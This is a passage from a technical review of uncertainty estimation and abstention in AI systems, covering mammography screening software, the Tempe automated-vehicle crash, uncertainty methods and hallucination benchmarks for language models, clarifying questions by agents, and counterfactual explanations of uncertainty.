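The study was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often on examinations that it tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between radiologists, and several other methods of analysis gave similar results. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, with an interval from −4.3% to 21.3%, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the overall increase in detection.

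It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the software's ability to abstain. The software issued warnings when it was confident and disagreed with the radiologist, not when it was in doubt. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the group that used the software. A second reader might have found some of these cancers anyway.

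The software's confident labels were sometimes wrong. In the same group, radiologists still read all 154,891 examinations tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The study did not show this in practice at any site.

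More recent results are harder to interpret. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a mammography system that indicates how reliable its own reading is. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In the German program, doctors found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, so a system that called every woman healthy would be correct about 99.4% of the time. The lower figure of 94.6% suggests that the test cases included far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

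### Groups that benefit less

Abstention can improve average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which models learn misleading shortcuts. For example, doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with a chest tube. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may still need a diagnosis.

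On a language task, the model's accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. For the next-worst group, accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs of faces, the model relied partly on gender, and its accuracy for the worst group fell as it abstained more. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of softmax confidence gave similar results.

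A model that relies on a shortcut makes confident errors, which a confidence threshold does not remove. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 cases from a group right, 10 of them with high confidence, and 60 wrong, 30 of them with high confidence. If it abstains on all the low-confidence cases, its accuracy for the group falls from 40% to 25% on the 40 cases it still answers.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in a training method that makes accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. In models trained this way, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often lack.

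Another reply is that these figures cover only the cases the model answers, and people may do better on the ones it hands over. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it deferred more often for those over 70, for whom the diagnostic model raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. This recovered much of the lost performance but did not beat the radiologists. Deferral also would not help a patient whose case the system keeps because the model is confidently wrong.

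### When reviewers have too many cases

Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer is available at a fixed cost. If a system hands over 300 cases a day and the staff can read 200, the backlog grows by 100 a day. The cost of a handover then includes the harm from waiting, so the threshold for handing over a case should rise. The problem can get much worse under severe shift, where the weighted conformal method that Lawal and colleagues tested effectively abstained on 85% of cases.

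Better uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of cases a system hands to a person. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to a system that learns to defer. For pleural effusion, the system then handed over 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96.

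Where people already read every case, as in breast screening, abstention reduces their work instead of adding to it. But the cases that remain take longer to read than the ones removed. In the German study, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Skipping those tagged as normal would have removed 59% of the examinations in the group that used the software, but only about 46% of the reading time. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed a UK trial of AI-assisted breast screening but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

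### The Tempe crash

Some systems cannot simply stop and wait for a person. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB investigation reconstructed what the software concluded about her:

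| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
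| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the software responded with less cautious assumptions. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving toward the car's lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

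The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay out of concern about false alarms, much as Tesla's designers had tuned the Williston car to avoid unnecessary braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

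The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

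A gentler response to the early uncertainty could have worked, because the car had room to stop without an emergency maneuver. At 20 meters per second, braking within the software's normal limits takes about 42 meters. The car was 74 meters from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it was still about 48 meters away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle.

A car that brakes for every doubtful object creates other dangers. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to unnecessary braking, but they show that slowing down in traffic isn't always safe.

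Designers can respond by giving the system more than two choices. The reasoning behind Chow's rule also applies to easing off the accelerator, keeping a larger distance or alerting the operator early. These actions are less disruptive than an emergency stop, so they are worthwhile at a lower level of doubt. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed maximum braking to reduce the force of an impact, and put a second operator in the car. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

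## Language models: measuring doubt and admitting it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it has a predictive distribution over its vocabulary, but none of these distributions gives the chance that the finished answer is true.

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain why methods for classifiers do not carry over directly to language models. A classifier uses one distribution to pick from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model has a new distribution at every token and can write a practically unlimited number of answers. Multiple-choice tests, like some of those in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, avoid the problem by listing the options, but chatbot users rarely supply such a list.

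Different answers can have the same meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives a probability of 0.50 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to "The capital is Paris". Its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.50, although the answers that name Paris have a total probability of at least 0.95.

Most of this research aims to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. The usual method flags an answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Kang and colleagues consider it an advantage that this requires no search engine or other outside source, but it also limits the method, which never checks the answer against the facts.

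### From token probabilities to semantic entropy

The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x)$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before the $l$-th one. This sequence probability falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.005. Averaging the logarithms over the tokens removes this effect but can hide a single doubtful fact. If 19 tokens in a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the one that gives the date has 0.2, the average corresponds to 0.91 per token.

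Both scores cost almost nothing, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But they mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording.

Semantic entropy tries to remove the doubt about wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it as a detector of hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the answers can differ.
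2. Use a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, to compare the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten answers to "Where was the physicist Lise Meitner born?" include six that name Vienna in various wordings, three that name Berlin and one that names Prague. With the share of answers in each group as its probability, the semantic entropy is

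$$-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers named Vienna, the entropy over meanings would be zero. An entropy over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits for any ten differently worded answers, whether they named one city or ten. Two answers belong in the same group only if each implies the other, because "Vienna" implies "somewhere in Austria" but not the reverse. A common version of the formula also uses the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, instead of only counting them.

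Ten samples give a rough estimate. If a model names the wrong city 10% of the time, all ten answers will still agree about 35% of the time. The method also requires generating ten answers instead of one, then making up to 90 comparisons, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair can be compared in both directions.

Related methods use degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. The degree score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the ten answers about Meitner score 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54.

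Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so it is 1.30 bits whether the user sees "Vienna" or "Prague". A score for the answer can count how many of the other samples contradict it, which is four out of nine for "Vienna" and all nine for "Prague".

### Stated confidence and internal states

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. In one version, the model receives the question and its own answer and states the probability that the answer is correct. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True". Stated confidence needs only one extra request, and it works when a company does not release token probabilities.

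But the model generates its stated confidence as text, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to how often the model is right. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stated confidence was too high. A correction fitted on held-out questions could fix this, provided the numbers at least rank the answers well by how likely they are to be correct.

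Probes use the network's internal state instead of its output. While processing a question, a language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear probe predicts how far the model can be trusted from a weighted sum of the activations $h$, $u = w^\top h + b$, where the weights $w$ and offset $b$ are learned. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, trained such probes on the activations at the last token of the question, so the estimate was available before the model began its answer. A probe needs access to the network and example questions with known answers, and like any classifier, it may fail on questions unlike those examples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) examines where in a model these signals arise.

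### Tests on questions with one right answer

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on five language models, using 539 factual questions that each have one right answer. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 98% of a sample. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones with six of the methods. Semantic density measures how much probability lies on answers close in meaning to the one given, and CoCoA multiplies a token score by the answer's disagreement with the other samples:

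| Method | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 12B | Qwen 2.5, 14B | Llama 3.3, 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.731 |
| Degree score | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.720 | 0.855 | 0.730 |
| Semantic density | 0.872 | 0.799 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.794 |
| CoCoA | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.749 |
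| Stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.819 | 0.921 |

(8B means 8 billion weights.) All the methods do much better than chance, so premise 1 holds fairly well for questions of this kind. Semantic entropy is only slightly better than plain sequence probability, which needs only one answer. Stated confidence improves from the smallest model to the most capable one, where it is the best method by a wide margin. However, GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 questions correctly, so its score of 0.921 depends on how the method ranked 28 errors.

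In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. They ranked the degree score and a closely related method best overall across seven measures when the model gives only a final answer, but the advantage did not appear in every test. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the AUROC on trivia was 0.70 for both semantic entropy and the degree score, 0.71 for the average token probability and 0.58 for stated confidence.

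On the mathematics problems, which the model had to answer without writing out its working, semantic entropy fell to 0.46 and the average token probability to 0.39, both below chance. The model got only about 2% of these problems right, so the figures are imprecise, but they show that a small model can be at least as confident in its wrong answers as in its few correct ones. Ou and colleagues found that every method gave larger models lower uncertainty values. As with ensembles of image classifiers, an operator would therefore have to choose a new threshold after switching to a larger model.

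### When a model repeats a false answer

No method based on agreement can detect an error that a model makes consistently, however many samples it draws. If a model has wrongly learned that Meitner was born in Berlin, it will name Berlin ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be zero. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure the consistency of a model's answers rather than their correctness, so they miss stable false beliefs and may create a false sense of safety.

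These methods measure consistency, which can still be evidence of truth. Tomov and colleagues prove why this works when a question has one right answer. If the answers are widely spread, none of them has a high probability, including the right one, so high entropy always indicates ignorance. Low entropy indicates knowledge only if the model does well on average. Suppose a model's average negative log-likelihood is 0.2, and on half the questions it gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99. Their theorem then implies that this answer is wrong on at most about 9% of those questions. On a topic where the average is 2, the limit rises to 87%, which is almost no guarantee.

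Agreement is therefore most trustworthy on topics where the model is usually right. An operator can learn little from a general trivia test about how trustworthy agreement is on a specialized topic where the model has learned many falsehoods. This is the difficulty with premise 3.

Comparing different models can help if they have learned different falsehoods. Tomov and colleagues measured the disagreement between three models from different developers. On TriviaQA, a set of questions that each have one right answer, this disagreement scored 0.85 to 0.87 at ranking questions by the models' ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy from one model scored 0.73 to 0.91. But models trained on much of the same text may share its misconceptions.

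Developers can also apply conformal prediction to text. ConU, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues tested, uses it to turn uncertainty scores into sets of answers. A set of sampled answers can contain the right one only if the model produced it. If the samples miss the right answer for 15% of questions, no such set can reach 90% coverage. Developers must then draw more samples, accept lower coverage or add an option for "something else". ConU's score, with an AUROC of 0.70, ranked Qwen3-1.7B's trivia answers no better than semantic entropy did.

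### Several right answers and unclear questions

A model's answers can vary even when it knows the subject. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. Which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one right answer, insulin, but which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several. A well-informed model may name a different drug each time it is asked the second question, so semantic entropy will be high.

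To test this, they needed to know how a perfectly informed model would divide its probability. They estimated it from how often each answer appears together with the question's key terms in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own probabilities to these. The table gives the range over six models of how well each method ranked the questions by this quantity, and 0.5 is again chance. MAQA and AmbigQA are sets of questions with several possible answers:

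| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods did worse than chance at ranking the models' ignorance. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no formula based only on a model's probabilities can solve this problem, because a single predictive distribution cannot separate noise from ignorance, as is also true for classifiers.

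Their standard is stricter than safety requires, because Premise 1 only requires uncertainty to be higher where the model is more often wrong. If a user asks for one component of the fire triangle, a model that says "oxygen" 98% of the time and gives the other two answers 1% each is always right. Their standard still puts it off by 3.1 bits, which counts as severe ignorance.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured this more directly. Each of its 539 questions has a second version with several right answers, any of which counts as correct, and a third version so vague that nobody could answer it without more information. For the third version, the only correct response was to ask for clarification or decline. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy and stated confidence:

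| Model and method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B: semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B: stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B: semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B: stated confidence | 0.819 | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.624 |
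| GPT-4.1: semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4.1: stated confidence | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 | 0.656 |

When a question has several right answers, uncertainty estimates suffer most for large models. This may be because a small model has learned only one of the answers and repeats it, while a large model has learned several and alternates between them. If so, the estimates get worse as models learn more.

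Vague questions cause the opposite error. The models picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Three of the five models never asked what the user meant, and the highest rate was 3.5%. This is partly because the instructions required one short sentence containing only the answer. Still, an operator who relies on low uncertainty would accept these answers.

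*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, by AmbigQA's count, more than half of natural queries are ambiguous. Good results on trivia with a single right answer are therefore weak evidence of how well an uncertainty estimate will work in ordinary use.

### Why models guess

A model may have a usable internal signal of doubt and still answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

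Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to score answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when $p(1-t)$ is greater than $(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. This is Chow's rule applied to test scoring. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point per question on average by answering, so it should decline.

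The scoring rewards good decisions but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to make them. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the real figure is 40%, then at a threshold of 0.5 its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.2. Training on such scores might teach it to decline more often, but only if some internal signal separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. Someone also has to choose the threshold. A person looking for ideas may want every guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want a threshold of 0.99, so a model has to follow the stated threshold instead of learning one fixed level of caution.

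Another objection is that false answers may be unavoidable. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) cites work showing that nothing can fully prevent models from giving wrong outputs. But a model that always declined to answer would make no false statements, so the limit applies to models that have to keep answering. The practical question is how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid a wrong one.

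### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a public benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0. Like Kalai and colleagues, the firm justifies the penalty by arguing that scores without one encourage models to attempt every question.

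When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models also know much more than they did in 2025, so this comparison is not a controlled test of the scoring rule.

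The benchmark reports a separate hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

It leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. These are some results from autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers:

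| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | Current list |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | Current list |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and are based on the older version of the test. The October figures come from the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November figure comes from its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The change from 51% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect the new questions, so it does not show that OpenAI's models now guess more.

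The two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that a model may guess more when it reasons longer, perhaps because it finds a plausible answer to more questions. One pair of figures is weak evidence for this, but it does show that a hallucination rate is incomplete without the effort setting used to measure it.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. A model with a high rate can still be right in most of its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, but only about 13% of its definite answers are wrong.

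A hypothetical model that is right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 2% has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score is 48, well below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. With a threshold of 0.9, which deducts 9 points for each wrong answer, the hypothetical model would score 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29 for the same answers. A user should prefer the model with more right answers unless they cannot tolerate errors, in which case they should prefer the one that declines more often. Claude Fable 5.2 might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, which Kalai and colleagues propose to test.

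The hallucination rate is also a flawed target for developers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the firm's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14, so the model loses points for a right answer. The net score does not have this problem.

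Companies' own figures can differ greatly from independent measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for that model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were corrected the same day to 2% and 9.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92% for the same two models. The measures clearly differ, and the choice of denominator alone can create such a gap. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and two incorrectly has an error rate of 2% but a hallucination rate of 100% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

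### Agents that can ask or look things up

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web, editing files or making bookings. Small chances of error add up over these steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 61%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the chance rises to 78%. A confidence of 99% may therefore be too low for one step of a long task, even if it would be reassuring for a single answer.

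An agent also has more options than answering or declining. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that one number, or even separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, is not enough to choose among these options. They point out that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can change during a conversation. Uncertainty from an unclear request looks irreducible until the agent asks a question, and a gap in knowledge can prove irreducible if a search finds nothing.

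They propose three directions for research. The first is to detect what a request leaves out, which can include the task itself as well as details. The second is to have agents ask follow-up questions. The third is to express doubt in words, by explaining its cause, the remaining options and the information that would resolve it. They also accept that the traditional numerical measures remain useful in some areas.

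A user might ask an agent to book a flight to San Jose, which could mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. If the agent gives California a 70% chance, and a wrong booking counts as a loss of 100 and a question as a loss of 2, then booking the California flight without asking has an expected loss of 30, so the agent should ask. Looking up both airports would not help, because only the user knows which city they mean. If the agent were unsure about the airline's baggage rules, it could find the answer with a search, and asking the user would only annoy them.

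*Why Don't You Know?* draws the same distinction. A lack of knowledge calls for a search or an abstention, an unclear question calls for a request to clarify, and a question with several right answers needs none of these. A single uncertainty score cannot separate these cases. An agent that settled on California without asking and gave it a 99% chance would calculate an expected cost of only 1 and book the flight. The low uncertainty that the study found on vague questions would cause this mistake.

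Newer models may be better at noticing vague questions. The study also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. It scored each uncertainty estimate by how much the remaining answers improved when the model withheld its most uncertain ones, where 0 is no better than random choice and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding vague questions lowered the score of stated confidence from 0.86 to 0.31 for GPT-4.1, but only from 0.63 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.39 for GPT-5.6. The degree score, which depends on agreement between samples, fell from 0.62 to 0.20 for GPT-5.6. An agent's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to when it should ask the user than the consistency of its answers. But these tests used single questions, so they do not measure whether the estimate stays useful after an agent has built 20 steps on an early misunderstanding.

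## Uncertainty as an explanation for the people who use a model

Surveys often credit uncertainty estimates with making neural networks easier to interpret. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write that the estimates do this by highlighting ambiguous inputs, and that the size and contents of prediction sets can help identify difficult classes.

Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and reports a 40% chance of error. The doctor learns that the prediction is doubtful, but not whether the doubt comes from a shadow near the heart or a blurred corner of the image. The doctor would need other methods to find that out, or to understand how the network turns pixels into a diagnosis.

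Seoni, Jahmunah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Application of uncertainty quantification to artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of 145 medical studies, that tools for explaining predictions do not capture overconfidence or assess whether a decision is reliable. For example, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a diagnosis can look equally convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. This is a good reason to show an uncertainty estimate as well, but the estimate may also be overconfident, and a doctor cannot tell that from a single X-ray. The argument appears in the review's introduction, and the 145 studies do not test it because the search excluded papers on explainability.

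A score without a reason is also hard to act on. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might assign a 60% chance that this praises the service. If its training data contained few such hedged phrases, the developer should collect more of them. If readers would disagree about the sentence anyway, more data will not help and a person has to judge.

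### Tracing doubt to the input

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations, or CLUE. The method looks for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model confident, and presents the changed features as the explanation. If a credit model is uncertain about an applicant but would be confident if the recorded income were higher, the income is part of the reason for the uncertainty.

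A search over the raw values can end in meaningless changes, such as faint noise across an image or an applicant aged −10. CLUE therefore searches with the help of a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress training inputs into short codes and rebuild them. If $g(z)$ is the input rebuilt from the code $z$, and $x_0$ is the original input, the method looks for the code that minimizes

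$$H\big(y \mid g(z)\big) + d\big(g(z),\, x_0\big)$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the answer $y$ and $d$ is a weighted distance. Suppose the original has an uncertainty of 0.9. One change lowers it to 0.1 at a distance of 0.5, for a total of 0.6. A smaller change lowers it to 0.3 at a distance of 0.1, for a total of 0.4, so CLUE prefers the smaller one.

Antorán and colleagues checked such explanations on artificial data generated from a model whose true noise they could calculate. They compared CLUE with two other methods on versions of five datasets, for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When they scored the methods on removing uncertainty while keeping the input realistic, they counted CLUE as best in eight of the ten comparisons, but their figures show it best in six and tied in a seventh. When they scored closeness to the original input instead, CLUE was best in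 only four.

They also ran a user study with machine-learning graduate students, ten for each type of explanation. Each question showed a person on whom the model was uncertain and a similar person on whom it was certain. The student then had to predict whether the model would be certain about a third person. These are the average scores over 18 questions:

| Source of the "certain" example | Correct predictions |
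|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by other people | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large for such a small study, and the last row shows that a poor explanation can be worse than a random example. But the students were predicting the model's uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that a doctor or loan officer would catch more errors.

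Several different changes may remove the same doubt, but CLUE normally returns only one. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes within a chosen distance, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a summary that developers can use to audit a whole model. The explanation can also be misleading because of the autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues made it too small, the highlighted changes partly showed what the autoencoder could not reproduce rather than what made the classifier unsure.

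CLUE also does not help with confident errors. Antorán and colleagues generated explanations only for the most uncertain cases, roughly 20% of each test set, which would exclude mistakes made with high confidence.

### Pixel maps and ambiguous concepts

Uncertainty is simpler to display for networks that label every pixel, such as those that outline tumors. These networks produce a predictive distribution for each pixel, so a developer can color the image by entropy. A doctor might then see a bright band where the edge of the tumor is unclear. Ruijs and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical images in which Monte Carlo dropout balanced reliability and accuracy well for this kind of work.

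A per-pixel uncertainty map shows where the output is uncertain, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image. A network labels each pixel partly by what surrounds it, so a bright artifact can make the labels next to it uncertain. A classifier that gives the whole image one label has no such map.

Concept bottleneck models first estimate concepts that people can name, such as whether a review praises the food, and then predict the final label from those estimates alone. Mukherjee and colleagues built a version called CREDENCE, in which five small networks estimate each concept. If their estimates run from 0.6 to 0.8, the user sees that range. The variance between the five estimates is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on how often human annotators disagreed, estimates how ambiguous the text is.

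CREDENCE was tested on restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Its ambiguity estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. Without the output trained on disagreement, CREDENCE's correlation also fell to 0.356, so its advantage comes from the disagreement labels, which many datasets lack. With the same underlying language network, the correlation between its epistemic estimate and the model's errors was 0.287, which is better than the 0.189 of a comparable ensemble but still weak.

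Mukherjee and colleagues then divided the reviews at the median of each estimate and proposed a different response for each group:

| Epistemic estimate | Ambiguity estimate | Accuracy | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Human review |
| High | High | 65.3% | Abstain |

The plan sends human reviewers the group in which the model is most often right, and automates decisions on a group in which it is wrong about 21% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues justify the reviews on the grounds that reasonable people may disagree about an ambiguous text. This makes sense for a publisher moderating comments, but an operator who wants to prevent errors should have reviewers check the groups with a high epistemic estimate.

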